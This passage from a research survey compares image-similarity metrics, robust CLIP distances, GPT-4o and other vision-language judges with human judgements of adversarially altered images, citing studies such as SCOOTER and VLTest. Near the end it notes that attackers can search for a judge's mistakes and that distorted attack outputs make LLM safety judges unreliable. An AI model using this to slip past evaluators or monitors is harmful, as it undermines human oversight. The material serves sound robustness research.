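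Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit the image changes in an attack on networks from Laidlaw and colleagues' Perceptual Adversarial Training. At a limit of 0.5, one such network's accuracy was 9.8% when the attack measured distance with LPIPS and 0.2% with R-LPIPS. The comparison may overstate the weakness of this defence, because R-LPIPS gave much smaller values than LPIPS in the earlier test, so the same limit may allow larger changes. The evidence that people could not see the changes is a set of sample pictures.

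Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a certified distance in *LipSim*. Their network's features cannot move farther than the image does in the L2 norm, so adding a perturbation δ to one image changes its distance to any other by at most ‖δ‖₂.

The guarantee also covers comparisons in which a person chooses which of two candidate images is closer to a reference image. Perturbing the reference cannot reverse LipSim's choice while the perturbation's L2 norm is smaller than

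(farther candidate's distance − nearer candidate's distance) / (L2 distance between the candidates' features)

If the candidates lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.4 from the reference and their features are 0.5 apart, no perturbation with a norm below 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 can change the choice.

On NIGHTS, a set of human comparisons of synthetic images, one version of LipSim matched 82.9% of people's choices. Its guarantee covered 66.4% of the choices at a norm of 36/255 but only 23.5% at 108/255. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of norm 108/255 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by about 0.28 of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

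LipSim also withstood larger perturbations than the guarantee covers. At a perturbation norm of 2, one version still matched 72.2% of human choices, down from 85.6% on clean images, while DreamSim fell from 96.2% to 0.9%.

LipSim guarantees that a small perturbation cannot produce a large distance, which would cause a wrong rejection. It doesn't guarantee that images that look different are far apart, so a visible change can still be wrongly accepted. A network that gives every image the same features would satisfy the guarantee, but it would accept every change because the distance between any two images would be zero. Human comparisons of clean images rule out such a network, but they don't include a search for images that look different and have a small distance between them, as Kettunen and colleagues' first attack did.

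In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) add certificates to existing measures, including LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim. They add random noise to the network's features 2,000 times and take the median score, which gives upper and lower bounds on the score for any small change in the features. To find how large an image change these bounds hold for, they divide the size of the feature noise by the fastest rate at which the features can change at that image. The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee because this step uses a linear approximation, as does Balda and colleagues' threshold for fooling a model.

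Training a robust measure of image quality also requires knowing how people would rate perturbed images, which is what the measure is supposed to predict. A classifier's training can assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the label, but people's quality ratings fall slightly when a perturbation becomes visible. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, point out that earlier methods corrected the ratings with another computed measure, which could be open to attack. They instead use clean images with known ratings as reference points and train the measure to keep each attacked image in its place between them. This avoids the second measure but assumes that the perturbation is at most slightly visible. On one dataset, the rank correlation with human ratings under attack rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84, where 1 would mean the same order.

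### A model trained to replace readers of CT scans

Medical physicists sometimes build a model specifically to stand in for a human observer. Hospitals want to use the lowest radiation dose at which a reader can still find what matters in a CT scan, but having people read thousands of test scans at each dose is slow. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, studied a neural network that does this reading instead. They used 30,000 scans of a plastic test object, many of which contained one faint cylinder 3 to 7 millimetres across. Human readers had rated from 0 to 3 how confident they were that a cylinder was present, and had marked its position. The network learned to predict both the rating and the position.

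Balli and colleagues write the human reader's answers as h(x) and require that the perturbation leave them unchanged, so that h(x) = h(x′). This is the oracle condition, except that the reader gives a rating and a position instead of a class. The network is both a stand-in for the reader and the target of the attack, so if the condition holds, a successful perturbation exposes a difference between the network and the reader.

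The fast gradient sign method changed the network's confidence rating in up to about 75% of cases, using perturbations that Balli and colleagues describe as visually imperceptible. A slower attack that looks for smaller perturbations succeeded in 52% of cases against the rating and 55% against the position. Adversarial training reduced the slower attack's success against the rating to 7%. Both before and after this training, the network found the cylinders in unaltered scans about as well as the human readers did, so a test on such scans would not have revealed its original vulnerability to these attacks.

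Balli and colleagues didn't show the perturbed scans to readers. A confidence rating for a barely visible cylinder is probably easier to change than the name of an animal in a clear photograph. A perturbation too faint to notice as noise might still move a reader from "possibly present" to "probably present". If so, some of the network's changed ratings would match the reader's, and adversarial training would teach the network to keep its original rating when it should change it.

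### Changes that a model ignores and people do not

Wrong acceptances arise when a stand-in ignores something that people use. Metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent, can help find such cases. *MAME* describes a method for finding metamers with human feedback. In the two-value example, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) are metamers for the target model, whose margin is 1 at both, but the oracle labels the first A and the second B. For the oracle, (1, 0) and (1, −100) are metamers, although the target model labels them differently.

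If a model processed images as people do, its metamers (different images that produce matching responses in the model) would also be equivalent for people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used model metamers to compare artificial and biological networks, and concluded that they are insensitive to different changes in their input.

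Controversial stimuli are images made so that two models disagree. A person's answer therefore shows that at least one of the models is wrong about each image. Both changes in the table at the start of this section produce controversial stimuli for the two stand-ins. The first stand-in is wrong about (1, −2.5), and the second is wrong about (−0.4, −1). Ordinary test images rarely separate two accurate models. Reznik and colleagues used controversial stimuli to show that robust networks draw their class boundaries in different places from people. The method cannot reveal an error that both models make.

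In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by searching for perturbations that exceed a set L2 norm but leave the model's correct label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still labelled every perturbed image correctly, with almost full confidence, after the objects had turned into coloured noise.

Borji compared five people, who could also answer "cannot tell", with VGG-11, a second network that the attack had not targeted. Borji also tested both on images with random noise of the same L2 norm as the adversarial perturbations. The table shows how often each gave the original label.

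| L2 norm | People, attack | VGG-11, attack | People, random noise | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 96.5% | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 48.5% | 5% | 14.5% |

The human figures are rough. The 8% comes from 12 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 25%. Some of the gap also arises because people, unlike the network, could answer "cannot tell", and they did so for 83% of the attacked images at the largest size.

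Borji's main evidence for a gap between people and models is the performance of the second network, VGG-11, which the paper substitutes for human accuracy. The small human test suggests that this substitute errs in both directions. On attacked images at a norm of 16, VGG-11 kept the original label about six times as often as people did, so it would accept many images that people could not read. It would also reject images that people could still read, since people recognised objects under random noise at norms of 2.5 to 8 much more often than the network did.

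These images mostly fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance adversarial example, because people usually see no class in them rather than a new one. They are still a problem for any method that uses a network to determine whether a large perturbation preserves the label. If ResNet-18 were the stand-in, an attacker who could search against it could find images that keep their original label under the network but no longer show anything recognisable.

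A second network can catch some of these cases. VGG-11 rejected about half of the images at a norm of 16. Another test attacked a different network on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. There, a second network kept the original label for only about 10% of images at one large perturbation size and for none at the largest. Borji also tried a detector that flags an image when its features lie far from those of the training images. It flagged every attacked CIFAR-10 image until the attacker added the detector's score to the search. The detection rate then fell to zero, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

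### Do better models narrow the gap?

The best evidence that they do comes from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. CLIP is a family of networks trained to match images with their captions. The paper uses the distance between two images' CLIP features as a perceptual distance and tests it before and after adversarial training. The table shows how often several distances matched people's choices on NIGHTS and on BAPPS, the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected for LPIPS. The attack could change each pixel value of the reference image by up to 4 steps.

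| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

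Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images, but here it improved agreement with people on both clean and attacked images. The paper suggests that the training suppresses nonrobust features, which carry little meaning for people.

The gain is much smaller on BAPPS. Choosing at random would match people half the time, so a score of 29.2% means the attacker could still reverse most of the choices. Some of this weakness may come from the comparisons themselves. People often disagree about the BAPPS patches, and when two patches are about equally close to the original, a slight change in the distance is enough to reverse the ranking.

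Fine-tuning a model on human choices brought it closer to people on the comparison task, but not on every other task. The paper also used each distance to recognise sexually explicit images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. One robust CLIP model correctly classified 88.6% of harmless images before fine-tuning on NIGHTS and 78.4% afterwards. The paper suggests that such models may overfit to the comparison task.

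A larger network did not help either. Robust versions of a large CLIP model matched 87.2–89.1% of human choices on NIGHTS, compared with 90.6–91.9% for smaller models with a similar design. But the large model came from a different original training run, so its size may not be the cause of the lower agreement.

Borji found no improvement on large perturbations. An adversarially trained network that classified 45% of images correctly under ordinary attacks still kept its label on every image in the reversed attack. Borji also tested a vision transformer, a type of network that tends to rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Relative to its accuracy on clean images, the transformer was worse than VGG-11 at recognising images made against ResNet-18 at every norm from 2.5 upwards. It should have been better, because the attack destroys texture faster than outlines.

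The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different errors. The CLIP experiments measure whether a distance changes too much when an image changes by 4 steps, an error that adversarial training is designed to prevent. Borji's attack tests whether a model's prediction stays the same under changes with an L2 norm of up to 16, which is 32 times the limit that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Training a network to keep its prediction under small perturbations does not train it to change that prediction when a large one destroys the image.

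## How stand-in judges compare with human ratings

The most direct way to test a stand-in is to give it and people the same altered images and compare their answers. The SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues does this for visible modification, which its definition treats as a separate condition from the label. It compares people's ratings of how modified an image looks with image-quality metrics and with the output of GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input).

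### How SCOOTER collected its ratings

In the main study, 346 participants each saw images from one of six attacks. Three attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours from photographs of real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

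Every attack targeted the same ResNet-50 network, which was trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. The researchers started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single object, had no obvious editing and were easy for the network to classify. Participants saw only altered images that the network had misclassified.

After a colour-vision test, participants had to pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks. Participants did not see the altered images beside their originals, so the ratings measure whether an image looks suspicious on its own.

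### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test checks whether two averages differ. If it finds no significant difference, the images may look equally real, or the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. An attacker could therefore make an attack appear imperceptible by recruiting very few participants.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two averages differ by more than a set margin, and requires evidence that they do not. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 rating points. One part of the test checks whether real images average more than 0.2 points higher than altered ones, and the other whether they average more than 0.2 points lower. An attack passes only if both possibilities are rejected at the 5% significance level.

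Suppose real images average 0.90 and altered ones 0.85. If the plausible range for the true difference is 0 to 0.10, the attack passes. With few participants, the range might be −0.25 to 0.35, and the attack would fail despite the same averages.

The researchers chose the 0.2 margin by drawing millions of random groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments. Across these groups, the average rating of real photographs varied most in the SemanticAdv experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11. The margin therefore reflects how much the choice of participants can change the rating of unaltered images, not how large a difference would matter to an attacker.

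| Attack | Success against the network | Real images, average rating | Altered images, average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed, and even the smallest difference was more than five times the margin. A study with too little data can also fail an equivalence test, so failure alone does not prove that altered images look different. But here the p-value for the relevant part of the test was 1.000 for every attack. The differences were so far above the margin that a test of whether real images score more than 0.2 higher than altered ones would have been highly significant.

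A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to fool networks it cannot access. Only 108 of its images fooled the ResNet-50. People gave them an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real images, so this attack failed too.

People's ratings of real photographs also depended on which attack had produced the altered images shown alongside them. In the AdvPP experiment, real photographs averaged only 0.59, and participants spent about 8 seconds on each image, compared with a typical 6 to 7 seconds in the first four experiments. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtle alterations made people less sure about the real photographs. Ratings of altered images are therefore hard to interpret without ratings of real photographs from the same session.

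The attacks were probably more visible because they targeted a robust network, which usually takes a larger change to fool when it is confident about an image. The same attacks might be subtler against an ordinary network. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also tested DiffAttack, showing eight participants one image at a time and asking whether it was original or modified. Participants judged 57.0% of the DiffAttack images and 91.5% of the clean images to be original. This gives a sensitivity d′ of about 1.2, so people could still detect the attack, though not reliably.

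### GPT-4o on the same images

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for participants and asked it to rate each image separately on the same scale. It rated 95.8% of real images positively, with an average rating of 1.81. In the table, the gap is the average rating of real images minus that of altered images.

| Attack | Altered images GPT-4o rated as modified | GPT-4o's average rating | GPT-4o's gap | People's gap |
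|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | 2.44 | 1.87 |

GPT-4o is a better stand-in for ranking attacks than for judging single images. Its gaps put the attacks in the same order as the human gaps, except that DiffAttack comes first instead of third. All six of its gaps are far above 0.2, so its averages would lead to the same conclusion as the human ratings. But it failed to flag about 70% of the AdvPP images, and its average rating for them was on the "real" side of the scale, while people's was on the "modified" side.

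AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) suggests why a vision-language model might miss such changes. It reports that features needed to judge image quality are lost when the model's visual part is aligned with its language part. This explanation fits ACA less well because ACA produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

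GPT-4o was also more confident than people about real photographs, which received an average human rating of only 0.87 across the six experiments. A stand-in for human perception should match people's uncertainty, although higher confidence would be useful in a forgery detector. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged whether single images were real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real images and 56–64% of the edited ones, depending on the type of edit. A program that caught every edit would be a poor stand-in for these viewers because it would reject many images that they accepted as real.

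### Image-quality metrics on the same images

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks by eight computed measures, seven of which compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, measures how far apart two sets are in the average and spread of their features. For each measure, the best attack received 5 points and the worst received none.

NCF came first with 31 points, although people found it the most visible attack. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human ratings, scored lowest, with 17 and 11 points.

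Differences in set size may explain part of this reversal. NCF fooled the network on about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs and AdvPP on only about 240, so NCF's set shows almost the same subjects as the original set, whatever their colours. The Fréchet distance was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP, and across the six attacks, larger sets generally had smaller distances. A low distance may therefore reflect a high success rate more than a realistic appearance.

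The study also tested 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. For each attack, it calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the images' average human ratings. TOPIQ, a neural-network metric, matched human ratings most consistently, with a correlation of 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack. For the other four attacks, no metric had a correlation above 0.17.

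Some of these correlations are low partly because the human averages are noisy. Images for NCF, DiffAttack and ACA averaged only about two ratings each, so even a perfect metric would have a correlation well below 1. The evidence from AdvPP is stronger because each image had about ten ratings and the best correlation was still only 0.10.

The metrics also measure how far an altered image is from its original, whereas participants rated the altered image without the original beside it. An ACA picture can differ from its original almost everywhere and still pass as a photograph. Researchers nevertheless use such metrics as evidence about human viewers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), for instance, uses SSIM, LPIPS and similar measures to assess "human imperceptibility".

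An attack's success against other networks is a poor predictor of its visibility to people. Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of four additional networks each image fooled. For every attack, the rank correlation between this count and the human rating was between −0.16 and 0.08.

### Costs and limits of the study

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215 ($293), including payments to people who fail the checks. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, roughly one sixtieth as much.

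The human participants had a median age of 29, and people from South Africa were overrepresented. Participants used their own screens, which differed in resolution. The altered images came from attacks on a single network. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is several generations behind current models.

Participants rated only how modified the images looked. They did not name the objects, so the study did not test whether the attacks preserved the label. This is a particular concern for ACA, which often draws the main object abstractly.

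### VLTest, a judge of whether the answer stays the same

In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) use a vision-language model to check the other condition, that an alteration preserves the correct answer. VLTest looks for errors in models that take images and text as input. The tasks are deciding whether a caption matches a picture, deciding whether a statement about two pictures is true, and answering a question about a picture.

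VLTest alters images by encoding them as a grid of reusable visual elements and replacing some of the elements. It alters texts by rewording them. In one example, it changes the shade and texture of a blue tennis court and replaces "women" with "females" in the caption describing the players. The tested model accepts the caption after either change alone but rejects it after both, although the caption still describes the picture.

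Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, acts as the judge in two separate steps:

1. It receives the original image and text, their correct answer, and the altered input. It returns "preserved", "changed" or "invalid", or abstains. At this stage it does not see the tested model's output.
2. It receives the same material with the tested model's output, and returns "correct" or "incorrect", or abstains.

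VLTest reports a failure only if the first step's verdict is "preserved" and the second's is "incorrect". In oracle notation, the first step checks whether g(x′) = g(x), and the second compares f(x′) with g(x′).

In the main experiment, VLTest found 148,314 altered inputs on which a tested model no longer gave an accepted answer. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, and in 1.4% the model's new answer was also correct. The remaining 2.1% were invalid or led the judge to abstain. Counting every changed output as a failure would have raised the failure count by about 22%.

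The check also has to cover the whole altered input. In 8.3% of the 110,152 cases where VLTest changed both the image and the text, the two changes together altered the correct answer, although neither would have done so alone.

### Validation of the judge against people

Nine computer science graduate students who were not authors of the paper labelled samples of the results. Two students labelled each input, and a third settled disagreements. They decided on the expected answer before seeing the tested model's output, and they did not know the judge's verdict. Their agreement on whether the answer had changed was 0.82 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

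The students agreed with 88.8–94.6% of the failures reported by VLTest's standard version, depending on the task and the type of failure. Duan and colleagues also used the judge with other methods of generating inputs, where the lowest agreement was 80.0%, based on a small sample (95% confidence interval 56.3–94.3%). The judge's mistakes included overlooking a change in the correct answer and marking a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

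High agreement is easier to achieve when most candidates are real failures. For inputs with both parts altered, VLTest's strictest category also requires the tested model to handle each change alone. The judge accepted 77.5% of the candidates for this category, with a precision of about 93% when the students' labels are weighted by task. The students agreed with 85–95% of its rejections. If about 10% of the rejected candidates were real failures, accepting every candidate would have been right about 74% of the time, so the judge reduced the share of false reports from roughly 26% to 7%.

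On these figures, the judge wrongly accepted more cases than it wrongly rejected. Roughly 4,600 to 9,000 of the 85,390 accepted cases would be mistakes, compared with about 1,200 to 3,700 of the 24,762 rejected ones. Duan and colleagues note that giving the judge the original answer may bias it towards "preserved".

Earlier automatic checks were less reliable. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that two validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected nearly two thirds of the images from one generator of handwritten digits, although people could still read them. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer validator designed to align more closely with human judgement.

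### Tests with newer models

Some tests from 2026 use more recent models than GPT-4o, but most examine only part of the task. A judge is most reliable when it only has to compare an answer with a known one. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge given the correct answer agreed with people on 99.0% of 300 items. In all three disagreements, the judge marked a correct answer wrong. This task resembles VLTest's second step, so the result does not show that a judge can tell when an alteration has changed the correct answer.

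That harder question also arises for text, where an attack should preserve a passage's meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgments with those of two people on 150 examples. Cohen's κ, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person and 0.63 between the two people, so the model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

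Recent models also do well on questions about image content. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 93.1% and 92.4% of safety questions about AI-generated images. The human results were 89.1% and 90.1%, and GPT-5.2 scored 87.1%.

Stand-in judges are less dependable at noticing that something in an image has changed. *OddGridBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the one element in a grid that differs slightly from the rest. Accuracy across the 19 models tested, including GPT-5, rose as the difference grew from imperceptible to clearly visible. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, found the right element in only 27% of grids. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six models judged whether single pictures of faces were AI-generated. For faces made with Gemini 3, their average detection rate was 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

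A judge that saw a benchmark's images in training might also wrongly report that an altered picture keeps its old label. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) found a similar error when it tested 36 models on edited versions of famous photographs. After a public figure was removed from a picture, models still named that person in up to 72.7% of responses. Some models could tell the replacement face from the original when shown the faces alone but still judged the whole photograph authentic. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have seen the original images.

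In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) found a pattern similar to GPT-4o's in a study of visual search with 1,250 people. Models and people tended to make more errors on the same searches, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. But in complex searches, the models were heavily biased towards either "present" or "absent". A judge can therefore rank images by difficulty much as people do and still give the wrong yes-or-no answer.

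Agreement among several models does not solve this problem. Four judges in *Grounding-Driven Attack* agreed with one another 84–98% of the time, and the highest agreement was between two OpenAI models, which may share flaws. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) asked three human experts and three recent models, including GPT-5.4, to rate 60 altered image-text pairs, but reported the average over all six raters, which can hide a difference between the models and the experts.

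### What a judge can screen for

A vision-language judge can cheaply reject attacks whose changes are obvious. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images and few real photographs, there is little reason to run a human study of that attack's imperceptibility. But an image that GPT-4o does not flag may still be altered. Going by the SCOOTER figures, if a set were half real images and half AdvPP images, about 42% of the unflagged images would be altered, so the absence of a flag would be only weak evidence that an image is real. With NCF images in place of AdvPP images, the figure would be about 5%.

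A judge given the original and its answer can also remove many cases in which an alteration has changed the correct label. VLTest shows that this is practical for more than 100,000 inputs, too many for people to label. People still need to measure the judge's error rate for each new attack and task, because VLTest's precision varied with both. A sample of 20 images leaves a wide margin of error. If the true precision is about 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 images.

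A few raters per image may be enough when the question is about the image's label. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), 30 people rated whether an object could keep its name after an alteration. The average of three ratings per image pair had a reliability of 0.80, where 1 would mean that the choice of raters had no effect.

Human checks matter most when an attacker can search for the judge's mistakes. VLTest generates its image changes in a fixed order, without optimising them against the judge, so its precision may not hold for images an attacker selected because the judge accepts them. Even without such a search, attacks can make a judge less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models used to judge harmful text could score well on ordinary examples and still become unreliable on the distorted outputs that attacks produce. The validation sample that people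 label therefore has to include images from the attack under study, produced with the judge in the loop if the attack uses it.
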